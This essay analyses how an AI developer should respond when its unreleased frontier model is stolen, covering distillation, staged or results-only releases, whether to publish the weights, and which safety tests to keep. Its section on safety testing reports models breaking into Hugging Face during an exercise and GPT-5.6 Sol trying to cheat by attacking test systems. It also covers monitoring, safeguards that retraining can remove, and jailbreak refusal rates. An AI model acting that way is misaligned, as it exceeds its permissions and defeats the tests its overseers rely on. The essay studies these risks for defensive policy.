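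It is unclear how much a rival gains this way. According to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), a White House memo from April conceded that imitators don't reproduce an American model's full abilities, but they can sell something similar at a lower price and strip out its protections.

The dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the most useful case because it concerns speed. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said in July that Moonshot had distilled Fable to build K3. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) quotes the researcher Braden Hancock, who thought this nearly impossible because Fable had been publicly available only since July 1 and Moonshot released K3 about two weeks later. Fable was also on sale for three days in June, so Moonshot had a little more time than he allowed.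 Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI added that distillation matters less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. *On Kimi K3*, an independent assessment, calls K3 "somewhat distilled" and puts it months behind the best closed models. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "entirely unfounded".

Releasing a model two months early gives imitators about two more months of its outputs to train on. That extra material has declining value if Hancock and Lambert are right, but two months could be a large part of the developer's lead if the agencies are right that distillation is the core of the imitators' strategy.

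The distillation risk from an early release comes from companies that don't have the stolen weights. The thief can already distil the model as much as its chips allow, and nobody can stop it by closing accounts. If one Chinese company stole the model and keeps it to itself, an early release helps the other five on the agencies' list. If the Chinese government stole it and shares it with all six, they already have more than distillation would give them, and the objection nearly disappears. The developer will rarely know in the first weeks which of these happened.

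A developer can make distillation harder. Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies* reports that the agencies recommend detecting suspicious accounts and questions, subtly altering the answers that suspected imitators receive, and sharing information with other model providers and cloud companies. These measures work better if the developer sets them up before launch, and rushing the release would also leave less time for that.

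### Releases that competition hurried

No company is known to have released a model early because of a theft. The closest evidence is OpenAI's response to two strong rival models in 2025, when it hurried less than the headlines suggested.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 and cost less. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it impressive and promised much better models, according to Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025). In *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* (2025), BGR quotes another line from his post, "We will pull up some releases", and guesses that he meant o3, which OpenAI had already announced. OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini four days after the post, but Altman had said in mid-January that it was a couple of weeks away, so the promise probably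 brought it forward by a few days at most. The full o3 came out in April.

The second case is better documented. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and about two weeks later Altman declared a "code red" inside OpenAI. According to Fortune (2025), he wrote in his memo to staff that a new reasoning model would come out the following week and that it beat Gemini 3 in internal tests. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

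OpenAI denied that it had rushed. Executives told reporters that the model should not be seen as a response to Gemini 3, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, said that the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason it came out that week (Kahn, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, 2025). An executive in her position would say this either way. The better evidence is that selected customers had been testing GPT-5.2 for several weeks, so OpenAI must have finished it before the code red.

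Because of the code red, OpenAI put off other projects, including advertising, and moved staff and computing power to ChatGPT. Its chief research officer told Bloomberg that the company had declared several code reds before (*OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says*, 2025), so this one was less exceptional than it sounded.

*OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after 'code red' memo* reports that some employees did object, asking OpenAI to delay the release so that it could improve the model. IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'* repeats the claim, apparently from the same original report, so it has one anonymous source at best. Neither article mentions OpenAI shortening a safety test. The early testers Kahn names were business customers, such as Shopify, Zoom and the legal company Harvey, who were checking whether the model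 was good at their work. Their several weeks of testing therefore tell us little about how long OpenAI spent on safety.

Competition probably brought GPT-5.2 forward by a couple of weeks at most, and perhaps not at all. A thief that keeps the stolen model secret should create even less pressure than Google did, because it takes no customers. Investors could create pressure instead. Once a listed company has told the stock market that someone copied its next flagship model, its managers will want good news, and a launch is the obvious way to provide it.

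### The government may set the date

A company may not be allowed to release its model early. On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using it and Mythos 5, the less restricted version. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of what it considered a minor way around Fable's safeguards. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the order on June 30.

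OpenAI had a similar but milder experience with GPT-5.6. According to The Information, Altman told staff that the government had asked the company to start with a small group of partners, and that officials would approve access "customer by customer" during the preview. He hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also describes the request.

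Both governments and companies would have more at stake after a theft. Officials might want defenders to have the model quickly, or might want nobody else to have it. The June order suggests that a company planning to rely on its model to protect hospitals and power grids should find out who its users are before giving them access. Otherwise one letter could cut off the defenders while the thief keeps using the model.

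### A full, smaller or limited release

Anthropic's treatment of Mythos is the best real example of a limited release. When the company announced the model on April 7, 2026, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to eleven outside partners: seven large technology companies (Amazon's cloud business, Google, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco), the security software companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

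The partners could use the model for defensive work, such as searching their own software and open-source software for flaws. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use, after which the partners would pay. It asked them to share what they learned as far as they could, and promised to report publicly within 90 days. Some partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

In June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each first had to meet the company's security requirements, which was sensible because unauthorised users had reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access.

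Anthropic has since widened access and offered it at more levels. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes an arrangement from August in which a security product runs Mythos in the background and gives defenders only a proposed repair or an alert. Users cannot ask for an attack. In Anthropic's own version of the product, a person must approve every repair. Since October, security teams on any paid plan have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. The company keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse.

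| Form of release | What defenders get | Who could misuse it | What rivals could distil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | The model, minus whatever the filters block | Anyone who gets past the filters | Most of its abilities |
| Smaller version | A weaker model than the thief has | Anyone who gets past the filters, with a weaker model | The smaller model's abilities |
| Results only | Repairs and alerts | Very few people | Very little |
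| Limited release | The model with fewer blocks | Insiders and intruders at the admitted organisations | Little, if the company checks its users |

Selling a smaller version is the natural compromise for a developer that wants revenue, because a smaller model costs less to run and gives imitators less to copy. In *AI 2027*, the fictional developer OpenBrain does this with Agent-3-mini. But it is a poor way to avoid danger, because a model one step down still has most of the dangerous abilities and needs most of the safeguards. On one of Anthropic's hacking tests, Mythos 5.2 scores 76% and the less capable Opus 5.5 scores 68% without its safeguards. On a test of rediscovering known software flaws, the scores are 90% and 81%.

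Limited release has its own problems. Axios points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. Two large security companies were among the first eleven partners, while their smaller competitors had to wait. This would matter more after a theft, because the attacker would have the model and the excluded organisations would not.

The other limit is how quickly people can check, report and repair flaws. Anthropic named this as the bottleneck after the first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within two months. According to CyberScoop, three security organisations concluded in a joint report that defenders are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term because attackers using AI can exploit flaws faster than anyone can repair them. A company whose model is stolen can do much of the searching itself with its own copy, so it should give access to people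 who can write and distribute repairs before it adds more people who can find flaws.

Anthropic also had more time than a theft victim would. It expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and it described the restricted period as a window for defenders to get ahead. After a theft, defenders have only until the thief gets its copy running.

A limited release shortens different safety tests than a full release does. Vetting users and monitoring them can replace some of the filters, so tests of those filters can wait. Before release, the developer still needs to test how the model behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it, because the model would be working inside the systems of banks and water companies. A model would do more harm by quietly removing a safety check from a hospital's software than by misbehaving in a chat window. If those tests are unfinished,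 the easiest protection is to give users only the model's results and require human approval.

### Two stolen models

Suppose a company discovers on January 13, 2027 that someone copied its model that day. The thief will need two months to get the copy running, and the company had planned to start selling the model on April 13.

If the model is unusually good at hacking, the company should begin a limited release quickly. If it gives 50 makers of widely used software access by January 27, they will have about six weeks to use the model before the thief's copy is running. Had the company discovered the theft a month later, they would have about two weeks. Hospitals and power companies, which mostly install fixes written by others, could start with results-only access in February.

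A general release would come much later. Anthropic took nine weeks between announcing Mythos Preview and selling Fable 5. Nine weeks from January 27 is March 31, only two weeks before the planned launch. A company that already has good filters could be faster, but it would gain at most a few weeks of sales, and it would be offering a strong hacking tool to the public while defenders were trying to repair thousands of flaws. Evidence that the thief was passing the model to criminals would be a reason to give access to more defenders, but not to everyone.

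Suppose instead that the model is ordinary at hacking but doubles the speed of AI research. Releasing it early would do nothing about the thief and would shrink the company's lead, because serving customers takes chips away from experiments. In the earlier worked example, where the thief does research at half the developer's speed, the developer was seven months ahead by the fifth month after the theft. If serving customers slowed its research by a tenth throughout, it would be six months ahead. The revenue would eventually buy more chips, but probably not within five months.

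Releasing the model early would also help rivals that didn't steal it. For example, a company might do research at a quarter of the developer's speed on its own and at half the developer's speed with the model's help. Three extra months of access would then let it do additional research that would take the developer three quarters of a month. The developer could forbid this use in its terms of service, but the agencies' account of distillation gives little reason to expect rivals to comply.

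So the company should release the research model no earlier than planned, and sell a smaller version if it badly needs the money. The case for giving early access to government testers and a few outside safety researchers is stronger. They may find a fault that the company's own staff have missed, and someone else is about to run this model on AI research with no supervision the company can see.

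A real stolen model would probably be good at both hacking and AI research. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning, which also makes a model useful for AI research. In that case results-only access looks most attractive, because a software maker can receive a repair without being able to use the model for its own AI research. Defenders get most of what they need, and the thief is the only one outside the company who can use the model directly.

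## Publishing the weights so that the thief holds nothing exclusive

Under results-only access, the thief is the only outsider with a private copy of the model, which it can modify and the developer can't switch off. Publishing the weights would end that advantage by letting anyone have such a copy. The argument for publishing is that secrecy no longer keeps the model from the rival that stole it, and now holds back only allied governments, smaller companies and researchers, who had no part in the theft.

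The weak step in the argument for publishing is its claim about whom secrecy holds back. Secrecy also keeps the model from criminal groups, terrorists and hostile governments that had no part in the theft. The developer still has the model and can share it with its own government and with network defenders, so publication does little to change the balance between the two countries. It mostly helps people who were behind both countries, and whether that is good depends on what they would do with the model.

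### Zuckerberg's argument from theft

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the best-known version of this argument in an open letter in July 2024, when Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1. Some people wanted American companies to keep their models closed so that China could not have them. Zuckerberg wrote that this "will not work and will only disadvantage the U.S. and its allies", as TIME quotes him. He argued that China is good at espionage, a model fits on a thumb drive, and most technology companies are far from secure enough to stop a state from taking one. If all models were closed, he wrote, a few big companies and America's adversaries would probably have the best ones, while startups and universities went without. He also argued that if everyone has similar models, large institutions can keep individual bad actors in check because they have far more computers.

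This argument favors openness before any theft, because theft is likely. It doesn't easily apply to a company that kept a model secret and then had it stolen.

A company that always publishes its models gives spies little reason to steal them. Publishing only after a theft doesn't have this deterrent effect, unless the company has announced beforehand that it will publish any stolen model. Such an announcement might deter a state that wants exclusive use, but it would encourage anyone who wants the model to be public. A disgruntled employee could force publication by copying the file once, or perhaps just by convincing the company that someone had.

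A company whose secret model has just been stolen has probably not prepared it for publication. Publishing would also be a bigger financial sacrifice for OpenAI or Anthropic than for Meta, because they make their money by selling access to models and Meta, as Zuckerberg pointed out in his letter, does not.

Zuckerberg argues from the balance of power in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), which doesn't mention theft. He says that if one person had a superhuman AI hacker, that person could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use it to repair their systems and all systems would become safer. He thinks the most dangerous path is for leading companies to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. His argument fits the aftermath of a theft quite well, because he is worried about an ability that only one or two parties have.

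Other parts of the essay weigh against publishing a stolen model quickly. Zuckerberg calls even a two-month advantage "incredibly valuable" and supports the chip export controls that help America keep its lead. Publishing would give up that advantage to every foreign developer that hadn't stolen the model. He also wants AI companies to give the government unfinished versions of new models during training, so that it can secure critical systems early. Immediate publication would give defenders no such head start.

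Meta doesn't publish everything either. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta must be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). A year later the company released Muse Glimmer, a family of small models that run on a laptop, and promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, the most advanced model it already had on sale (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*).

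Many other companies now share some of his view. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July industry letter whose signatories included OpenAI, Google and Meta, argued that closed models can be breached too, and that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. It accepted that developers cannot control weights once they are published. Dario Amodei replied in a statement for Anthropic that the company had never advocated banning open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. But he rejected the assumption that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and that testing before release should settle the question. Neither side was discussing a stolen model, but the main question here is also whether access helps defenders or attackers more, and the answer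 probably differs from one kind of harm to another.

### Who could use the model, before and after

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides the people who might use published weights into four types. Ordinary users run the model unmodified, with tools others have made. Skilled developers can adapt it on a single powerful machine. Professional teams can retrain it fully and build systems around it. Well-resourced actors have money and computers comparable to a developer's. A limited release can exclude some of these groups, but publishing the weights gives all four access at once.

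Tse and colleagues expect the danger from the largest models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because these models need a lot of computing power. But they warn that one capable team can make an unsafe version and pass it on to people who could not have made it themselves.

A shortage of computers is a weaker barrier than it looks, because the user doesn't have to own them. Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that publishing the weights would let other organisations host the model on their own machines. If a developer published the weights of a stolen model, an attacker could likewise rent access to it from whichever host checked its customers least. Developers can also shrink a large model, as Meta did when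 it distilled Muse Spark into the laptop-sized Muse Glimmer models. Anyone with a large model's weights and a moderate budget could try something similar.

| Ability | Who has it after the theft | Whom publication adds | Computers needed for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Developer, thief, any defenders the developer admits | Criminals, other states, all other defenders | Modest, and easy to rent |
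| Help with biological weapons | Developer, thief | Small groups and individuals | Very few |
| AI research | Developer, thief | Other AI companies, American and Chinese | Very many, which few companies have |

Publication would also end any trade in the stolen file, because buyers could download the model for nothing.

### Hacking

The case for publication is most plausible for a model that finds security flaws, because defenders can use that ability as well as attackers. Zuckerberg cites Hugging Face, which used an openly available model to respond to its break-in. US allies have an additional reason to want the weights. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes US policy on who may use that model as volatile, and a foreign hospital system with its own copy would not have to worry about the next change.

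But a limited release already reaches the defenders who write the fixes, and most other defenders just install them. Publishing the weights would extend attackers' access from one thief, probably an intelligence service with particular targets, to every ransomware gang in the world. Even if a fix came out first, many victims would not have installed it, as WannaCry showed.

Models with public weights will catch up with the stolen model anyway, so the danger of publishing it depends on how much earlier criminals would get its abilities. Mantell and Stewart estimate the gap at six to seven months for cybersecurity, and it is longer for an unreleased model, so publishing on the day of the theft would probably give criminals the ability more than half a year early. The developer has a good reason to wait, because defenders with limited access to the model could use those months to repair the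 flaws it finds most easily, which would make publishing less dangerous.

If the thief published the weights, the argument for the developer publishing them would no longer apply, because no exclusive advantage would remain. A rumour that the thief might publish is a poor reason to publish first. Doing so would make certain a release that might not happen, and the developer could prepare defenders just as well by widening their access to the model on its own servers.

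### Biological weapons

A state that steals a model can usually employ biologists already, so the model's help with making a pathogen probably adds little to what the state could do. Such help would make the most difference to individuals and small groups who lack the training. A theft by a state doesn't give them the model, but publishing the weights would give it to all of them on the same day, and they would need hardly any computing power to have a few long conversations with it.

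The risk of a disaster depends partly on how many people hold the weights. If each person who tries to cause one has a chance *p* of succeeding, and *n* people try independently, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in 10,000, the risk is 0.01% with one attempt, about 9.5% with 1,000, and about 63% with 10,000. These numbers are invented, and most people who download a model will never try anything of the kind. But while the risk is small, it grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts, so if publication multiplied the attempts by 1,000, it would also have to make each one about 1,000 times less likely to succeed to keep the total risk from rising.

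Widespread defence might conceivably partly achieve that for hacking, but it is hard to see how it could for biology. Amodei worries that capable models could quickly help people weaponise pandemic-level viruses using widely available materials, while defence takes several years even in the best case, as with the Covid-19 vaccines. A critic of Zuckerberg's 2024 letter similarly told TIME that a virus can kill within days, while deploying a treatment can take years.

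Zuckerberg answered in 2026 that there are few precedents to go on. People have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because there is little money in it. He would control physical materials, which he thinks are easier to regulate than knowledge, and speed up the approval of treatments. Both measures are sensible whatever the company decides. He adds that if harmful examples begin to appear, "then we should adjust our strategy". A company can't do that for a model it has already published, as it could for one kept on its own servers, so his policy on biology is hard to combine with publishing a model that has this ability.

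### AI research

Exclusive access is dangerous here because a thief that does AI research much faster than anyone else could gain a permanent lead. Publishing the weights would give every other developer the same speed-up. Few organisations have enough chips to make much use of it, so the number able to exploit the model would rise from two, the developer and the thief, to perhaps ten or twenty. American organisations hold most of the chips in that group.

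Publishing the weights wouldn't slow the thief, though. In the earlier worked example the developer was seven months ahead of the thief by month five, and publication would not widen that lead. It would give the model to the developer's American rivals and to the thief's Chinese ones. An American rival with as many chips as the developer would be almost level with it on the day of publication. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a leader that is level with its nearest rival cannot do any safety work if it wants to win. So a developer that published to take away the thief's advantage would cut its own lead over American companies, as the theft cut its lead over China.

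Someone who fears a single company or state gaining a runaway lead in AI more than a close race will accept this drawback. Zuckerberg seems to, since he argues that several companies with comparable systems would check one another. But he also observes that a self-improving AI might get 100 times as much out of each chip, enough to outweigh everyone else even with a fraction of the world's chips. If so, publishing the weights would create equality only among those who can devote similar computing power to self-improvement. Startups and universities, on whose behalf he wrote in 2024, would still be far behind.

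### What the company could not undo

A developer that regrets releasing a model early as a hosted service can switch the service off. Once it has published the weights, it can only stop offering the file and ask other sites to do the same. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) suggests in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that a developer can also get people to stop using a harmful model sooner by offering a safer replacement. That would probably work on honest users, who have a reason to switch, but not on the people the company was worried about.

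Publishing the weights also makes the model harder to repair. When OpenAI found new failures in its long-running model, it paused access and added monitoring for everyone at once. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers of published models can't guarantee that anybody will install an update. They add that attackers can study a published model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Customers may already be using models related to the stolen one, so publication could expose those products to every attacker rather than only the thief.

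A licence would not help much. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that people connected with the Chinese military allegedly used Meta's models even though the company's terms forbade military use.

A published model can also become more capable. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that a little further training and longer reasoning have raised models' performance well above what their developers advertised. A test before publication therefore shows what people can do with the model at that time, and someone may be able to do more with the same weights a year later.

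### How well safeguards last in a downloadable model

Once weights are published, the only remaining protections are those inside the model, and current research gives little reason to rely on them. UK AISI finds that others can undo the protections added late in training within minutes and at little cost. Researchers have instead tried to make models forget dangerous knowledge, but Tse and colleagues find that these methods tend to leave it hidden and recoverable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best of them withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining, which is very little compared with the original training. The gap between what a model does with its safeguards and what it can do without them also widens as models get larger, so it is likely to be widest in the newest model.

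The much stronger defence mentioned earlier is leaving hazardous material out of the training data. UK AISI, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford found that this causes no significant loss of performance. However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it, and researchers don't yet know which training material produces which ability. Filtering is also unlikely to help much with hacking, if Anthropic is right that this ability comes from general skill at coding and reasoning.

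The bigger difficulty is that a developer has to filter the data before training, so the company can't apply filtering to the stolen model. It could train a new version on filtered data and publish that, but this would take months, and the thief would still be the only outsider with the original.

The developer would also need to test how harmful the model could become after retraining, since anyone can retrain a published model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identifies only one frontier release whose developer reported testing this beforehand, OpenAI's gpt-oss in August 2025. OpenAI retrained the model to be as harmful as it could make it and found that it stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. On a test of practical biological knowledge, gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model of the time, but other public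 models did about as well, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

OpenAI planned from the start to publish gpt-oss, and it still delayed the release over safety concerns. A company whose frontier model was stolen would need to run the same safety tests in less time, and it couldn't reassure itself that equally good models were already public.

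### LLaMA and miqu

Two companies have had to decide what to publish next after their weights spread against their wishes. One was Meta, which announced LLaMA on February 24, 2023, and offered the weights for non-commercial use to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted a download link on 4chan. Meta said it would keep sharing the model with approved researchers, and it asked sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face to take copies down. Within weeks, hobbyists were running small versions on laptops. In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had weighed the risks.

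In July 2023, five months after LLaMA (Lambert, 2026, *Open Language Models*), Meta published Llama 2 and allowed most companies to use it commercially. The LLaMA leak probably made that decision easier, because outsiders had improved the model for free and no disaster had followed. But Meta released a new model rather than publishing the leaked one on open terms. Llama 2 was trained on 40% more data, and Meta had tested and tuned its chat versions before release.

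The second case came in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. Users found it surprisingly good and suspected that it came from the French company Mistral. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model, which Mistral had built by retraining Llama 2. He didn't demand its removal, and jokingly suggested that the uploader credit Mistral. In February the company released a better model, Mistral Large, and kept its weights private.

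Neither case was a theft of an unreleased frontier model. In both, people outside the company already had permission to use the model, and one of them apparently passed it on. LLaMA was less capable than GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March, and Mistral had finished training miqu's original about four months before the leak. Both files were posted publicly online, so nobody held an exclusive advantage. The cases show how fast weights spread and how little a takedown achieves. They are weak evidence that publishing is safe, because neither model was capable enough to do great harm. Özcan and colleagues warn against treating the absence of catastrophic misuse so far as evidence of safety.

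### Releasing weights by degrees

A developer can publish a model in stages instead of giving the file to everyone at once. Tse and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, sort models into three zones. A developer can publish a green-zone model with ordinary precautions, but should release a yellow-zone model in stages or only to approved users, and should suspend the release of a red-zone model. Z.AI released its own GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI widened access through its servers, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.AI is one of the six companies that American agencies accuse of distillation, and it builds its reputation on publishing weights, so it has no obvious motive to exaggerate the need for caution.

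Under the framework, a release that would exceed the best closed models needs the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring afterwards. A stolen unreleased model may well be better than anything on sale, so it would need the longest preparation. But the case for publishing it is that the developer should act before the thief gets much use out of it.

Özcan and colleagues propose a kind of restricted access that suits a theft better. Approved researchers could download the weights after identity checks, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank vet the scientists who use their records, and others could work with the model in a closed environment without getting the file. After a theft, this would let an allied government or a safety institute have its own copy, which a change in American policy could not switch off. Each copy could also be stolen, so the company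 would have to insist on strong security. But the thief it fears most already has the model, so the extra risk comes only from other thieves and is somewhat smaller than before the theft.

*Thoughts on open source AI* proposes that a developer may publish a model once it has disclosed the threats the model creates and society has prepared for them. In its example, public models are two years behind the best private one. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that public models pose a limited threat of AI takeover because they are about six months behind closed models, provided those closed models are under control. Publishing a stolen frontier model would remove the gap that both arguments depend on.

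AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* opposes rules that would enforce a delay between closed and open releases, and criticises some bills in Congress that would have made it a crime even to download certain models. No such rule currently stops a developer from publishing weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in summer 2026 and decided against it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* finds no clear mechanism by which governments would restrict a release, though it considers restriction one of the strongest safeguards. Still, a government that cut off Fable 5's foreign users within three days of the model's launch would probably find a way to stop a developer from publishing a stolen model, if it learned of the plan in time.

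A developer could also wait to publish until other public models have caught up, when the added risk would be small. Tse and colleagues caution that many such small increases can add up. In the earlier example, the thief's copy is running by mid-March 2027 and the model goes on sale on April 13. With public models four to seven months behind, depending on the ability, comparable ones would arrive between August and November. The thief would have had a working copy for five to eight months by then, and publishing the original would take almost nothing away from the thief.

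## Whether to finish the safety tests

Some safety tests become more useful after a model is stolen, including some of the quickest. A few lose their purpose, because companies test a new model partly to decide whether it should leave their control, and a stolen model already has. Managers who want to move quickly may wrongly conclude that all the remaining tests have lost their purpose.

### What developers test, and how long it takes

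METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published a safety framework. The details differ, but most of the testing covers dangerous capabilities, the model's behaviour, or the strength of its safeguards. Developers do some of each kind of testing themselves and give some to outsiders.

Tests of dangerous capabilities measure the worst a person could do with the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. In each area, a model reaches the High threshold if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and the Critical threshold if it opens a new one. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Testers start with automated tests and can then bring in experts or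 commission laboratory studies. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best tools available, to approximate what a determined attacker could do with it.

GPT-6 Astra is the example with the clearest dates. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after a few days of internal tests, along with expert assessments, it could not rule out that the model had Critical hacking ability. It confirmed that level on September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), after expert-led tests in which the model turned previously unknown flaws into working attacks on a hardened browser. Testing therefore gave an early warning within days, but a firm answer took another three and a half weeks.

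Tests of behaviour check whether the model follows instructions, stays within its permissions and reports honestly on its work. After its models broke into Hugging Face during an exercise, OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in that exercise and added a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. A test like this may be quick to run once it exists, but discovering what to test for is slow. In July, OpenAI found new failures only after its staff had started using a long-running model, so testing behaviour for longer can't guarantee that the testing is complete.

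Testing the safeguards can take the longest. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers use their own staff, outside attackers, access programmes for researchers, and bug bounties, which pay people for finding ways past the protections. Anthropic's bounties on its filters against biological weapons ran for nearly five months, from April 20 to September 11, 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Anthropic has since built an automated system for finding such weaknesses, and announced in October that it had met its goal of matching everything hundreds of bounty participants could find together. If that holds up, future such tests could be much shorter.

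Outside testers who don't already know the model need time to assess it. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic asks outside reviewers to comment on a risk report within 30 days of receiving it. A developer can save time by having outside testers in place beforehand. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company began working in November 2026 with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from a secure environment on its premises.

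An unreleased model has probably been through only some of its safety testing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes containing models during research, then testing their alignment and monitoring them closely once staff use them, then adding protections against misuse at scale when customers arrive. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires measures against misuse only before outside release, though for models that are very good at AI research it also requires protective measures before high-risk internal use. So if a thief copies a model between heavy internal use and launch, the developer will typically have partly tested its behaviour but hardly tested its safeguards. That order of testing is fairly good if the model is stolen.

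### What testing still achieves

Defenders can use capability tests to learn what to prepare for, and the tests can also uncover some of the software flaws. While OpenAI was testing Astra on 20 recently disclosed weaknesses in widely used browser software, the model found and exploited two others that were previously unknown, and OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers. A developer whose model has been stolen would want many more findings like these.

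OpenAI treats any one capability test as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding ways to get more out of it. A thief will find them too, so the developer should repeat the tests every month or so with the newest tools and send defenders the new results, for as long as the stolen model is better than what others can get.

Testing also protects the developer from its own model. The theft doesn't make the developer's copy any safer, and the developer is probably running it on a far larger scale than the thief is. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that got into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as Sol use tools in trial-and-error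 training or in tests. This monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

After a theft, somebody will propose turning this monitoring off to regain speed. If monitoring slowed all of the developer's research by a tenth, the developer in the earlier worked example would lose about a month of its lead, as it would by serving customers early. Another incident like the one involving Hugging Face would do much more harm than that.

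An intruder who stole the weights may also have tried to modify them, so the developer has a new danger to check for. Google's framework covers theft and unauthorised modification of weights together. The developer can compare its weights with a backup from before the intrusion, which would reveal any change to the file. Changes to the training data, or to the code that trains the next model, are much harder to detect. Testing the model's behaviour is one of the few ways to check for them, but tests written before the theft may not be designed to detect this kind of tampering.

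### Which tests can wait, and which need repeating

Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates don't measure the risk from a thief, who can train the refusals away. If the developer doesn't plan to sell the model soon, it can postpone testing refusals, filters and account monitoring and have the staff work on capabilities instead.

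If the developer plans to sell the model, the safeguard tests matter more after the theft, because a thief with the weights can help others get past the safeguards. The developer should let its own testers work with the weights too, not just the public service.

The developer should repeat its capability and behaviour tests on the exact version that the thief copied. Models change a lot in their last months of training, and a copy made partway through may have most of the finished model's hacking ability but little of its safety training. OpenAI described Astra on September 1 as its most aligned model so far, and later that month it cancelled the next version for misbehaving. Test results for one version are therefore a poor guide to the next version, and presumably to the previous one.

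The stolen version also needs a harsher capability test, in which testers retrain the model. OpenAI's framework calls for this test if the company is going to release a model's weights. It lists a decision to publish weights among the changes that call for new tests, but it does not list theft. A capable thief can do everything with the weights that someone who downloads them can do, so a company should probably add theft to this list now.

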